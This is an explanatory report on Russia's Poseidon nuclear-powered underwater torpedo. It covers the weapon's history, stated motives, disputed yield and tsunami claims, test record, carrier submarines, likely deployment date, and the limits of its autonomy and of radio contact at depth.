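# Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo

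## What is Poseidon, and why did Russia build it?

Poseidon is a Russian uncrewed underwater vehicle that looks like an enormous torpedo. A small nuclear reactor powers it, and Russia designed it to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a port, a coastal city or a group of warships. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a briefing for the Hertie School in Berlin, put its length at about 25 metres and its likely top speed at 70 knots (130 km/h). An American Virginia-class submarine reaches around 25 knots and a conventional torpedo 50. Lemmer gave its maximum depth as 1,000 metres and its range as practically unlimited. These are outside estimates, and some Russian figures are higher.

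Poseidon's first Russian codename was Status-6, and the defence publisher Janes also lists its Russian index number, 2M39, and its NATO name, Kanyon. Russia is still testing it. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin announced that the reactor had powered the craft after a submarine launch for the first time, according to the Xinhua report in China Daily, *Putin says Russia has successfully tested Poseidon unmanned underwater vehicle* (2025).

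### Why a shield can look like a threat

Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening to retaliate. A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. As long as both sides have one, neither gains by attacking first, a condition called strategic stability. It depends on enough delivery vehicles (the missiles, bombs or torpedoes that carry warheads) and launch platforms (the submarines, aircraft and silos that launch them) surviving the first attack.

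Missile defence, meaning systems that shoot down incoming missiles, complicates this. If one country strikes first and destroys most of the other's missiles on the ground, a defence far too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles fired back. A government can therefore see its rival's missile defence as part of a plan to attack. It can respond by building more missiles or by building a weapon that missile defence cannot stop.

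### From the T-15 to Putin's speech

The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo predates the dispute over missile defence. In the 1950s Soviet designers worked on the T-15, a battery-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, meant for attacks on US naval bases. The navy never deployed it. In the 1960s the physicist Andrei Sakharov, later a famous dissident, proposed a torpedo with both a nuclear engine and a nuclear warhead, but by his own account naval leaders rejected it. Journalists tend to conflate the two projects. The BBC's *Russia reveals giant nuclear torpedo in state TV 'leak'*, for instance, dates Sakharov's idea to the 1950s. Lemmer treats them separately, and the distinction matters a little because Poseidon's reactor makes it more like Sakharov's proposal than the T-15.

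Status-6 became public in November 2015, when state television filmed a general studying a diagram of it at Putin's meeting with military chiefs in Sochi. DW's *Secret weapon plans seen on Russia TV* (2015) dates the broadcast on NTV and Channel One to 10 November. The diagram's text was legible for several seconds. In the BBC's translation, the weapon was meant to destroy economic installations on an enemy's coast and create "wide areas of radioactive contamination" that would be unusable for military or economic activity for a long time. The diagram gave a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a depth of up to 1,000 metres. Rubin, a submarine design bureau in St Petersburg, designed the weapon.

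Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that secret data had appeared in the footage and promised measures to prevent a repeat. Many people did not believe the leak was accidental. Steven Pifer, a former US diplomat, argued in Brookings' *Russia's perhaps not real super torpedo* that the Kremlin scripts Putin's television appearances carefully and that any producer would have called someone before airing a secret weapon. The Associated Press reported similar suspicions in *Did Russia accidentally reveal plans for giant nuclear torpedo*, published by the South China Morning Post. But there is no sign that anyone ordered the page to be shown, and *Russia Leaks Data About Doomsday Underwater Nuclear Drone* (Felgenhauer, 2015) described the three-day meeting as top secret.

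The evidence that the leak was deliberate is circumstantial but fairly strong. Just before the diagram appeared, viewers heard Putin complaining about American missile defence. Afterwards the government newspaper, Rossiiskaya Gazeta, published its own description of the weapon, without the diagram, which would be odd if the weapon was meant to stay secret.

A staged leak can still reveal a real weapon. In Covert Shores' *KANYON (Status-6) strategic weapon* (2015), the naval analyst H. I. Sutton pointed out that the few people following Russian submarine construction had expected such a weapon, because the test submarine Sarov suggested a very large, forward-firing one.

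The United States officially confirmed the project on 2 February 2018, when the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), a statement of US nuclear policy, listed a "new intercontinental, nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered, undersea autonomous torpedo" among Russia's projects. The review did not explain what "autonomous" meant. WTKR's *US says Russia developing undersea nuclear armed torpedo* (2018) reported the listing as the first public US acknowledgement of the system.

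Four weeks later, on 1 March, Putin presented the weapon in his annual address to Russia's parliament. RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* reproduces the Kremlin's English transcript with journalists' notes. Putin said the craft could travel between continents at extreme depth, several times faster than submarines and modern torpedoes, and could carry conventional or nuclear warheads. He also said nothing in the world could withstand it. The transcript lists "aircraft groups" among the weapon's targets, but Interfax's *Russia designs 'fantastic' unmanned subs* has "aircraft carrier forces", which makes more sense for an underwater weapon.

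Putin said that the reactor had completed years of testing in December 2017, was a hundred times smaller than a modern submarine's, and could reach full power 200 times faster. According to the transcript, he said those tests "enabled us to begin developing a new type of strategic weapon". By his own account, then, Russia had a reactor in March 2018 but was only starting to develop the weapon. The weapon had no public name until a public vote that month chose Poseidon.

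### The stated reason

Putin's explanation starts with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles to a single region each. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile base at Grand Forks, North Dakota. According to Putin, these limits left any attacker open to retaliation, which kept both sides careful.

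The United States left the treaty in 2002. It then installed interceptors in Alaska and California and opened a site in Romania, and another in Poland was almost complete. Putin said the system also included five cruisers and 30 destroyers. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited missiles and warheads but not the number of interceptors. Putin argued that if Russia did nothing, the result would be "the complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential", because the United States could shoot down everything Russia fired.

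American missile defence works mainly against warheads on ballistic trajectories, the high arcs that long-range missiles follow. Russia would therefore build weapons that avoid such trajectories. A nuclear-powered cruise missile would fly low on an unpredictable route, and Poseidon would travel underwater, where missile interceptors are useless.

Putin's grievance predates the Sochi broadcast. TASS's *US withdrawal from ABM Treaty created threat of disrupting balance of forces* records the same complaint in an earlier December address. Parts of his account are disputed. Putin said that Washington had rejected every Russian offer of cooperation, but RFE/RL's notes quote the US ambassador in Moscow saying in 2016 that the Russians had walked out of talks. The United States has long said that it built its system for limited threats such as Iran and North Korea. The Posture Review observed that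 Russia, despite its criticism, was modernising its own missile defences and designing a new interceptor.

The number of US interceptors also gives Putin's case little support. Pifer's Brookings article compared the 44 interceptors due by 2018 with some 1,500 warheads on Russia's long-range missiles. Even if every interceptor hit, they would stop about 3 percent of a full salvo. That comparison is a little unfair, since Russia fears that the shield could stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. But Russia would have to lose about 97 percent of those warheads before the 2018 shield could stop the rest, again assuming no misses.

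So the stated reason makes sense only if Poseidon is insurance against much better American missile defenses in the future. This is roughly the expert consensus that Lemmer reports. The analyst Michael Kofman, whom Lemmer quotes, thought improving Russia's existing systems would have been "infinitely cheaper".

### Other explanations

Missile defence may not be the only reason Russia built Poseidon. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2019) reported that some observers saw Russia's whole family of new systems as a response to missile defence, while others saw it as an attempt to gain a measure of superiority over the United States.

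Pifer leaned towards intimidation as the motive. The 2015 leak fitted a two-year pattern of what he called "nuclear saber-rattling", alongside bomber flights near NATO airspace and submarine incursions in Swedish and Finnish waters. The Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko similarly told the BBC that the leak warned Washington not to seek a nuclear advantage.

Pifer also suspected that the Kremlin's message was meant for Russians. The generals could work out that 44 interceptors would not stop Russia from striking back, but the public might not, and a frightening torpedo would reassure them. Putin gave the 2018 speech 17 days before a presidential election, and Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* judged that he aimed it mainly at voters because he had little to offer them on living standards. *Putin's Speech* (2018), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, instead stressed status, describing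 the address as a challenge to American leadership and a demand for an equal say in world affairs.

The arms industry may also have lobbied for Poseidon. Rubin had an obvious interest in a new weapon that needed new submarines, and Putin thanked "dozens of research organisations, design bureaus and institutes" and promised them awards, but neither fact shows that lobbying took place.

The navy may also have wanted more than a weapon of retaliation. Russia's defence ministry said in July 2018 that Poseidon would let the fleet fight aircraft carrier groups as well as strike coasts. Lemmer considers this a plausible part of the motive, but notes that a moving fleet is much harder to hit than a city. Lemmer also suggests that the project may serve partly to test small reactors for future underwater craft.

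Intimidation, electioneering and prestige explain the publicity around Poseidon fairly well, but they explain its development less well. Russia could have frightened people with a diagram on television, without running a reactor programme for years before outsiders heard of it. Fear of a future American missile shield remains the best-supported motive for the spending, though the navy's wishes and the industry's interests probably contributed.

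### Two megatons or a hundred?

Lemmer considers an explosive yield of about 2 megatons likely for Poseidon. That equals the energy of 2 million tonnes of TNT and is more than a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Lemmer also allows for a larger nuclear warhead or a conventional one.

Early reports gave a far higher yield. Days after the leak, Konstantin Sivkov of the Russian Geopolitical Academy told the BBC's Russian Service that the warhead could be up to 100 megatons. An NPR story, WHYY's *Buried in Trump's nuclear report*, still repeated the figure in February 2018, attributing it to "reports". It also quoted Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who described a zone of near-total destruction the size of a large metropolitan area.

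Very little evidence supports Sivkov's figure. His warhead would need to be far more powerful than the largest device ever exploded, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba", which yielded 58 megatons according to the BBC. In 2018, Putin mentioned only "massive nuclear ordnance" and gave no yield. Two megatons is also an estimate, but a warhead of that size would not be unprecedented, so it is the better figure to use.

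### The 500-metre wave

Sivkov also made the most famous claim about the weapon, that it could raise a tsunami up to 500 metres high and wipe out all life as far as 1,500 kilometres inland. Newspapers have written of a "radioactive tsunami" ever since.

The 2011 earthquake off Japan released vastly more energy than the warhead would, but only a small part of an earthquake's energy goes into the wave, so this common rebuttal is weaker than it seems. Research on explosions is a better guide. *Water Waves Generated by Underwater Explosions* (Le Mehaute and Wang, 1996), a survey for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, finds that large explosions can produce waves of considerable size. But on a long, shallow continental shelf, friction with the seabed drains the waves' energy before they reach shore. The survey reports a general consensus that even for very large explosions, the zone of breaking surf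 reaches little farther out than in a very large storm.

They estimate that on the US East Coast the water would run up the shore about as far as it would from a 24-foot (7-metre) wave, in addition to some general rise in sea level at the coast. Sivkov's 500-metre wave is roughly 70 times taller. A bigger warhead would not close the gap, because bigger waves break farther from shore and lose their energy there. Le Mehaute and Wang acknowledge uncertainty about wave heights, partly because much of the evidence comes from chemical explosives, and the damping is weaker where the shelf is short and steep. Neither caveat comes close to making a 500-metre wave plausible.

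Greg Spriggs, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached a similar conclusion in an interview that Pulse Nigeria carried. He said most of the wave energy would go back out to sea, and waves from a blast several miles offshore would carry only about 1 percent of the bomb's energy to the coast. The same warhead would do far more damage if it exploded above a city.

### A weapon meant to contaminate?

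The threat of contamination from a "radioactive tsunami" should be taken more seriously than the wave itself. The page shown in 2015 named contamination as a purpose of the weapon. Rossiiskaya Gazeta then speculated about a cobalt bomb, a warhead built to leave long-lived radioactivity, and compared its deterrent value with that of Perimetr, Russia's system for guaranteeing retaliation even if the leadership is dead. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, took the page's wording as a sign of a "very dirty" warhead in Arms Control Wonk's *More on Status-6/Kanyon* (2015).

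There is less evidence on the other side, but it is not negligible. No country has ever tested a cobalt bomb. In the part of his 2018 speech about weapons, Putin mentioned neither contamination nor a wave, and he named military forces, fortifications and infrastructure as the targets. If the Kremlin staged the leak to frighten people, it may also have chosen the most frightening wording.

Lewis's own argument also weakens the case for a special warhead. An ordinary nuclear explosion in a harbour would throw up radioactive water and spray. In the 1946 Baker test, the United States set off a nuclear device under water at Bikini Atoll, and the fallout clung to the target ships and was hard to remove. A standard warhead could therefore leave a port and its surroundings badly contaminated, though over a smaller area and for less time than a cobalt bomb. Although the 2015 page is good evidence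 that someone in Russia wanted such contamination, it is weak evidence that anyone built a special warhead to produce it.

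## How close are the weapon and its submarines to service?

Poseidon is not yet on combat duty, the Russian term for a weapon deployed and ready for use. The first submarine built specially for it reportedly went to sea in August 2026, six years after it was due to join the navy.

### The machine

A booster motor pushes Poseidon clear of its submarine before the reactor starts. According to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025), arms control experts have suggested that the reactor is cooled by liquid metal, which carries heat away well enough to allow a very small core. Putin has talked mainly about the reactor's size. IntelliNews' *Russia tests nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, Putin says* quotes him as saying that the reactor in Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, is ten times smaller than Poseidon's. The comparison does not give the power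 of Poseidon's reactor, which would help settle the argument over the torpedo's speed.

Published lengths for Poseidon range from 20 to 25 metres. Sutton estimates a length of 24 metres and a diameter of 2 metres in Covert Shores' *Poseidon Torpedo*. Russian state media also gave a length of 24 metres in early 2019, according to Janes' *Russia completes testing of Poseidon thermonuclear torpedo*. Gorbunov's *Под шум боя* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives 20 metres. ifeng translated that article into Chinese in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026).

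The reported weight is harder to believe. TWZ, relying on Russian media, gives 110 tons for a craft about 20 metres long and 1.8 metres across. A cylinder of that size displaces only about 54 tonnes of seawater, so the craft would weigh nearly twice as much as the water it displaces and would sink whenever it stopped. Torpedoes can be somewhat heavier than the water they displace because they generate lift as they move, but this gap is very large. Even Sutton's larger dimensions give a displacement of less than 80 tonnes, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

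No public measurement confirms Poseidon's reported range and depth, though sources keep repeating them. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives the same range of 10,000 kilometres and depth of 1,000 metres as the page leaked in 2015. In January 2026, Valery Polovinkin of the Krylov State Research Center repeated the depth and called the weapon "virtually invulnerable" in TASS's *Poseidon UUV is pinnacle in underwater drone development*. The range is easier to accept than the depth because a reactor would not run out of fuel on one ocean crossing, and a pump or bearing would probably fail before the fuel ran out.

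### Speed and noise

The highest speed estimates come from Russian state media. In January 2019, Military Periscope (2019) relayed a TASS claim of 200 km/h, with supercavitation as the explanation. A supercavitating torpedo travels inside a bubble of gas, which greatly reduces drag. Janes' figure of 107 knots, also from state media, is the same speed. A state television report by Mamrov (2026), *Главком ВМФ подтвердил наличие на флоте носителя беспилотников "Посейдон"*, still gave 200 km/h this July.

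In Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, Sutton wrote that the 100 knots in early reports "seems too fast" and that 70 knots was more plausible. He also considers the claim that Poseidon uses supercavitation, or travels inside a gas bubble to reduce drag, debunked. Supercavitating torpedoes use rockets, whereas Poseidon has pump jets, which are propellers inside a duct and need water to push against. A bubble would also be hard to maintain at 1,000 metres, where the water pressure is about a hundred times atmospheric pressure.

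Basic physics also supports Sutton's figure. The power needed to push a body through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so without a bubble, 107 knots would take about 3.6 times as much power as 70. That much power would be hard to get from a reactor small enough to fit in a torpedo. By October 2026 even Izvestia was giving 60 to 70 knots. A lower estimate of 54 to 56 knots, or about 100 km/h, also circulates, but it deserves less weight than Sutton's because its origin is unclear.

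Poseidon would need about 50 hours to cover 10,000 kilometres at 200 km/h, and about 77 hours at 70 knots (130 km/h). A long-range ballistic missile takes around half an hour, so the difference between the two speeds matters much less for attacking a city than for escaping pursuers.

But higher speed makes a submarine easier to detect. Navies find submarines largely by listening for them, and a submarine makes more noise the faster it goes, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. Water flows more turbulently along the hull, the machinery works harder, and the propeller blades can create small bubbles that collapse loudly. Great depth suppresses those bubbles, which would help Poseidon, but it does not silence the water flow or the machinery.

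At 70 knots, Poseidon would probably be fairly easy to hear but very hard to catch. A 50-knot torpedo could not overtake it and would have to meet it from ahead. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst, told Izvestia that only a few types of torpedo could intercept it, in theory and with a lot of luck. He also claimed that an enemy would find Poseidon only by accident when it was moving slowly at its working depth, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026).

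However, Poseidon cannot be fast and quiet at the same time. At a quiet 10 knots, a 10,000-kilometre trip would take more than three weeks. It might travel slowly most of the way and speed up near the end, but Russia has not said how it would use the weapon. No one has published a measurement of Poseidon's noise, so the detection ranges in articles about it are guesses.

### What Russia has tested

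Rubin and the Makeyev missile centre did preliminary research on such a weapon in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to the Izvestia article. Work on prototypes began in the mid-2000s, and the rescue ship Zvyozdochka and the test submarine Sarov later took them to sea.

The first launch that American officials reported took place on 27 November 2016. Pentagon officials told the Washington Free Beacon, a US news site, that intelligence agencies had detected the submarine Sarov launching the craft. This report is better evidence than most of what followed, because it came from a rival with its own sensors. But Putin's later statements imply that the reactor did not drive the craft that day.

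In February 2019 the defence ministry released a video that purportedly showed part of an underwater test. Sutton identified the object in it as an unarmed round painted for launch trials. Janes reported in a headline that month that Russia had completed testing, but in the article it expected factory trials to begin in the summer, so the completed tests were an early stage.

In summer 2021, satellite images appeared to show a Poseidon test round, or something of similar size, aboard the special-purpose ship Akademik Aleksandrov at Severodvinsk, the shipbuilding town on the White Sea. TWZ reported that this might point to new sea trials. In 2022, CNN's sources said that tests in the Arctic had probably failed, according to a later article in The New Times, a Russian magazine.

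In January 2023, TASS reported that the submarine Belgorod had launched mock-ups of Poseidon in "throw tests". These probably checked only that the launcher could eject the weapon safely, with no reactor running. Days later, TASS reported that industry had made the first batch of Poseidons for Belgorod and would deliver it soon. The Barents Observer's *Russia claims successful test of Poseidon nuclear-powered underwater drone* instead describes "test versions" that Russia had been making for years. That description fits the timing better than finished weapons would, since nearly three more years passed before the reactor first started after a submarine launch.

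### The test of 28 October 2025

Putin announced the most important test while meeting wounded soldiers at a Moscow hospital (Cyprus Mail, *Russia tests nuclear capable Poseidon super torpedo Putin says*, 2025). He said that after the launch Russia "started the nuclear reactor, which propelled the apparatus for a certain duration" (translation by Arms Control Today), and that this was the first time.

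If the reactor really finished its own trials in December 2017, this claim implies that Russia needed almost eight more years to get it to start after a launch from a submarine.

Outsiders could confirm little about the test. Putin did not say where it took place or which submarine launched the craft. The Barents Observer named Belgorod and Sarov (which the paper calls Saratov) as candidates. Belgorod had spent long periods away from Severodvinsk that year, and Sarov had recently left a shipyard there after a long stay. TWZ found few of the usual signs of a major test, such as movements of Russian support ships and NATO intelligence aircraft. The best clue came from Thord Are Iversen, who tracks ships using public data. In findings he called preliminary, Iversen spotted six unidentified vessels that day, well away from any civilian route, off the east coast of Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago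 where Russia has tested many weapons.

Norway's intelligence service declined to comment on the test. It had confirmed the flight of the Burevestnik missile a week earlier, so its silence is a slight reason to doubt the Russian claim, but a short underwater run is much harder to observe than a 15-hour flight. The test probably happened in some form, though the evidence that it succeeded is still mostly Putin's own statement.

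Even if everything Putin said about the test is true, it does not show that Poseidon can cross an ocean. The "certain duration" he mentioned could be minutes or hours. He boasted that the craft's speed and depth were unmatched but gave no figure for either from the test, and he did not say whether it steered itself to a chosen point.

### Belgorod and Khabarovsk

The navy commissioned Belgorod, one of the two submarines that matter most for deployment, in July 2022. It began as a cruise-missile submarine of the class that NATO calls Oscar II, and the shipyard rebuilt it into the longest submarine in the world, with room for six Poseidons. Russia describes it as a research vessel, and it does have other jobs, such as carrying deep-sea drones and a small nuclear-powered submarine. Its designers also meant it to lay a nuclear power plant on the seabed to run a network of sensors. These other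 tasks would make it awkward to use as a full-time nuclear deterrent.

Khabarovsk is the first submarine built to carry Poseidon. Nilsen reports that it uses the hull of the Borei class, Russia's newest ballistic-missile submarines, without the missile section, which makes it much shorter. It can reportedly also carry six Poseidons. Rubin designed it under a defence ministry contract of 19 June 2012, according to Lrytas' *Rusija atlieka naujo povandeninio laivo, skirto leisti branduolinius dronus, bandymus* (2026), and construction began on 27 July 2014.

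The ministry ordered the submarine more than three years before the Sochi broadcast and almost six years before Putin's speech. Those dates are some of the best evidence that Poseidon is more than a television stunt. They also make it hard to take literally Putin's remark that the 2017 reactor tests allowed Russia to "begin" developing the weapon. Work on the weapon, the reactor and the submarine had probably run in parallel for years.

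The Sevmash shipyard in Severodvinsk launched the submarine Khabarovsk on 1 November 2025, four days after the reactor test. Russian military blogs reported that it first went to sea on 17 August 2026. Nilsen found no official statement about the voyage, but Izvestia also reported in October that the submarine had been on sea trials since August. Russia has never explained the long delay.

In July 2026, Admiral Alexander Moiseev, the head of the navy, said that the fleet already had a carrier for Poseidon. He must have meant Belgorod, because Khabarovsk had not yet left port under its own power. RIA Novosti's *Носитель "Посейдона" уже есть в составе ВМФ, заявил главком* (2026) could mislead readers because it follows his claim with a line about Khabarovsk.

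### More submarines, and somewhere to keep them

Work on Orenburg, a sister ship to Khabarovsk, began in 2025. Nilsen reports that Russia has given no launch date for it and that the start of construction on a third boat is unconfirmed. Khabarovsk spent more than eleven years in the building hall. Later boats of a class are usually built faster, but at Khabarovsk's pace Orenburg would not be launched until 2036.

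The best-known figure for the size of the force, 30 or more Poseidons on four submarines, therefore looks ambitious. It appeared in reports in 2019, and Lemmer also gives a total of 30. At six per submarine, four submarines could carry only 24. Thirty would fill five, which matches TWZ's statement that Russia plans four more submarines after Belgorod, though only two of those four have names so far.

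Khabarovsk will go to the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a dedicated facility for Poseidon. Nilsen expects the second boat of the class to join the Northern Fleet. Severodvinsk already has a special port facility that supports the programme. Splitting the boats between two oceans would threaten both American coasts but make continuous patrols harder. According to the Izvestia article, at least one submarine should always be at sea on combat duty, so Russia will probably order more. A single boat cannot patrol continuously because every submarine needs time in port for maintenance and crew rest.

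### Could it wait on the seabed?

Some analysts believe that Russia has also worked on a version, usually called Skif, that would lie on the seabed until activated, but the evidence is weak. *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, a paper from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, reports that some American and Polish experts suspect Poseidon is a cover story for something else, perhaps a missile launched from the ocean floor. They point out that Poseidon's submarines belong to a unit that tests new underwater equipment and carries out intelligence and sabotage missions. The unit would therefore have the skills to place a weapon on the seabed, but that does not show that the weapon exists.

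In October 2026, Boltenkov came closer to the idea, saying that Poseidon itself could stay motionless in the ocean on combat duty and start its mission when it received a signal. But Boltenkov is an outside analyst, and no public test has shown this capability. A waiting Poseidon would also have to restart its reactor after weeks or months alone in cold salt water, which would be much harder than starting it shortly after launch. For now, Skif is best treated as a possible project rather than a known weapon.

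### Who runs the programme?

The defence ministry orders the submarines, Rubin designs them, and Sevmash builds them. Rubin also designs Poseidon. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, develops the reactors and warheads, according to Frederic Hauge of the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. After the 2025 test, Hauge called for sanctions on anyone doing business with Rosatom.

Poseidon's likely operator is the Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, a secretive body under the defence ministry known by its Russian initials, GUGI. The Lowy Institute's *Moscow's other navy* predicted in 2018 that GUGI would take over the weapon. GUGI's main work has been seabed espionage and engineering, and it already runs ships and small submarines that can survey, tap or cut undersea cables. If the prediction is right, it will also run part of Russia's nuclear deterrent.

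Russia's state armament programmes, the long-term plans for what the military buys, are secret, so Poseidon's place in them must be partly inferred. Khabarovsk's contract and original deadline both fall within the programme for 2011 to 2020. In 2018 an unnamed industry source told TASS that the next programme, for 2018 to 2027, included Poseidon and that the navy would receive it before the programme ended. Lemmer projects deployment in 2027, which fits that schedule.

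### When will it be ready?

On 26 July 2026, Putin told sailors in St Petersburg that work on Poseidon was in its final stages. "We are moving towards completing it and putting it on combat duty," he said, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). He gave no date. He had also said in 2024 that the tests were in their final stages, but at that point Poseidon had not yet run its reactor after launching from a submarine.

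Experts quoted in the Izvestia article of 29 October expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030, although its headline is that the navy has gained a new underwater weapon. One of them, Dmitry Kornev, thinks Belgorod will probably complete the full test programme before the weapon reaches combat units. According to the article, the navy should receive Khabarovsk within a year or two. A day later Vladimir Maltsev, who heads a Russian fleet-support movement, said only that Khabarovsk would join the navy soon (Sputnik, *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队*, 2026).

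Russia could load a few Poseidons onto Belgorod and declare the weapon operational early, and the Kremlin would have obvious political reasons to do so. Regular patrols would require much longer runs under reactor power, a finished Pacific base and more than one purpose-built submarine. Given how late Khabarovsk is, a first deployment by 2030 looks plausible, but a permanent presence at sea by then looks optimistic.

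## How autonomous is Poseidon, and could it be called back?

Poseidon would have to steer itself for most of its journey, because nobody is aboard and radio barely works at the depths where it is meant to travel. There is good reason to think it can navigate to a fixed target by itself. "Autonomous" can also mean that a weapon evades pursuers, chooses what to attack, or decides whether to attack at all. There is weak evidence that Poseidon can evade pursuers, and almost none that it can make either decision about attacking.

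A ballistic missile also flies itself to a target that people have chosen. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that it relies on automation to hold its course after launch. It works out its position using inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation, and sometimes the stars. Russia stopped aiming its missiles at the United States after the Cold War, but if they are launched without a flight plan, they reportedly revert to wartime targets, which people also chose. Few would describe such a missile as autonomous, even though it can't be recalled after launch.

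### Navigation without satellites

Poseidon cannot use GLONASS, Russia's equivalent of GPS, while it is deep under water, though descriptions often say that GLONASS guides it. Navigation satellites broadcast at around 1.6 gigahertz, and seawater absorbs most of that signal within about a centimetre. To get a satellite fix, Poseidon would have to slow down and put an antenna above the surface, giving up the speed and depth that protect it. More plausibly, the submarine would load an accurate starting position before launch.

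Sutton suggests in *Killing KANYON* (2018) that Russia may have built Poseidon partly because it can operate without any satellites. Russia could lose some or all of its satellites in a nuclear war.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their small errors add up. If they drifted by one nautical mile (1.85 km) a day, Poseidon would be about 6 kilometres off course after a 10,000-kilometre trip, which would take 77 hours at 70 knots. A 2-megaton explosion could still severely damage a large city from that distance, but the craft might run aground before reaching a narrow harbour. It could correct the error without artificial intelligence in the modern sense, by comparing sonar soundings of the seabed with a stored map.

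### Where the claim of artificial intelligence comes from

The claim that Poseidon could use AI to escape its pursuers goes back at least to December 2016. Horowitz and colleagues cite an 11 December article by the Russian military commentator Vladimir Tuchkov on the news site Svobodnaya Pressa. Sputnik's *Pentagon Deems Russian Nuclear-Capable Drone Sub a 'Major Strategic Threat'* (2016) summarised Tuchkov's views a day later and added that Status-6 had "elements of artificial intelligence", which would "hypothetically" let it act independently thousands of kilometres from its submarine.

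This evidence is weak. Tuchkov was an outside commentator who also said the weapon had a 100-megaton warhead and a drive train costing only about $12 million. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making the weapon sound formidable. The same article said that naval ships would control the craft remotely using "ultra-long waves", which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that it would act independently.

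"Elements of artificial intelligence" could also mean if-then rules written by people. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish machine learning from such rules, which militaries have used for decades, including in nuclear operations. A rule for Poseidon might be to turn away and dive if its sonar picks up a torpedo ahead. Such rules work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too easy to fool and too likely to behave in unintended ways to run nuclear operations without human control. They expected cautious governments to adopt it late. They also argued that a country afraid of losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would accept more risk from automation. Russia fits that description fairly well, so the general argument about caution does not rule out AI aboard Poseidon.

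Sutton instead expects simple, reliable operating modes and fairly direct routes, with speed and depth protecting the craft. This seems the better guess. At 70 knots, Poseidon's own noise would drown out much of what its sonar might pick up, leaving it little information to plan clever manoeuvres. Any extra system could also fail during days alone at sea.

Later descriptions have done little to settle the matter. In 2022 Lemmer still listed the degree of autonomy as an open question. The Izvestia article of October 2026, in ifeng's translation, calls Poseidon a "robotised" underwater system, a term that would fit almost any uncrewed craft.

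### Choosing a target and deciding to attack

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own targets. It would not need this ability to attack a port city, because planners can enter the city's fixed position before launch.

Ships are different because they move. Suppose a submarine launches Poseidon at an aircraft carrier 700 nautical miles (1,300 km) away. At 70 knots the trip takes 10 hours, by which time a carrier moving at 30 knots could be up to 300 nautical miles from where it started, in any direction. According to Lemmer, Poseidon would need to either stay in contact with Russian commanders or track ships on its own, for example with passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Either would be hard to do without risking detection.

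Ordinary homing torpedoes already track ships by sound, but usually over short distances and after a crew has picked the target. If Poseidon had to search hundreds of miles of ocean for something that sounded like a carrier, it would in effect be choosing the target. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a nuclear weapon with this ability could hit the wrong target, or even a third country, after people deliberately launched it. Russia's stated plan to use Poseidon against carrier groups is therefore the best reason to suspect more autonomy than a coastal strike requires. The plan is not proof, though, because the navy may have no workable way to carry it out.

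There is no good evidence that Poseidon would start an attack on its own. Even the most ambitious version Lemmer considers, which would roam the oceans for months, would wait for an order. Russia's Perimetr system also leaves the final decision to duty officers in a bunker, according to Horowitz and colleagues, although accounts differ on how much of it is automatic.

### Why radio barely reaches it

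Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave entering it drives currents that turn the wave's energy into heat. Engineers describe the loss with the skin depth, the distance over which the strength of the wave's field falls to about 37 percent:

δ = √(2/ωμσ)

In this formula, δ is the skin depth in metres and ω is the angular frequency, which is 2π times the frequency in hertz. The magnetic permeability μ of seawater is about 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, nearly equal to that of empty space. The conductivity σ is about 4 siemens per metre, though it varies with temperature and salt content.

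Navies often send messages to submarines at very low frequencies, around 20 kilohertz, where the skin depth is about 1.8 metres. At 100 metres, or 56 skin depths, less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the field just below the surface remains. Poseidon could not receive these messages at that depth, let alone at 1,000 metres.

Lower frequencies reach deeper. ZEVS, a Russian transmitter on the Kola Peninsula, operates at 82 hertz, where the skin depth is about 28 metres. Nearly 3 percent of the field remains at 100 metres, enough for a sensitive receiver to use. At 1,000 metres only about 2 parts in 10 quadrillion remain, and a stronger transmitter could not make up for that loss.

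An 82-hertz wave is more than 3,600 kilometres long in air, so the transmitter needs antennas tens of kilometres long. No ship could carry one, which makes Sputnik's story about ships steering the craft by "ultra-long waves" hard to believe. The link is extremely slow, so it could carry a short code meaning "turn back" but hardly a stream of updates on an aircraft carrier's position. Poseidon could not reply on it, so Moscow might never learn whether the weapon had received a recall.

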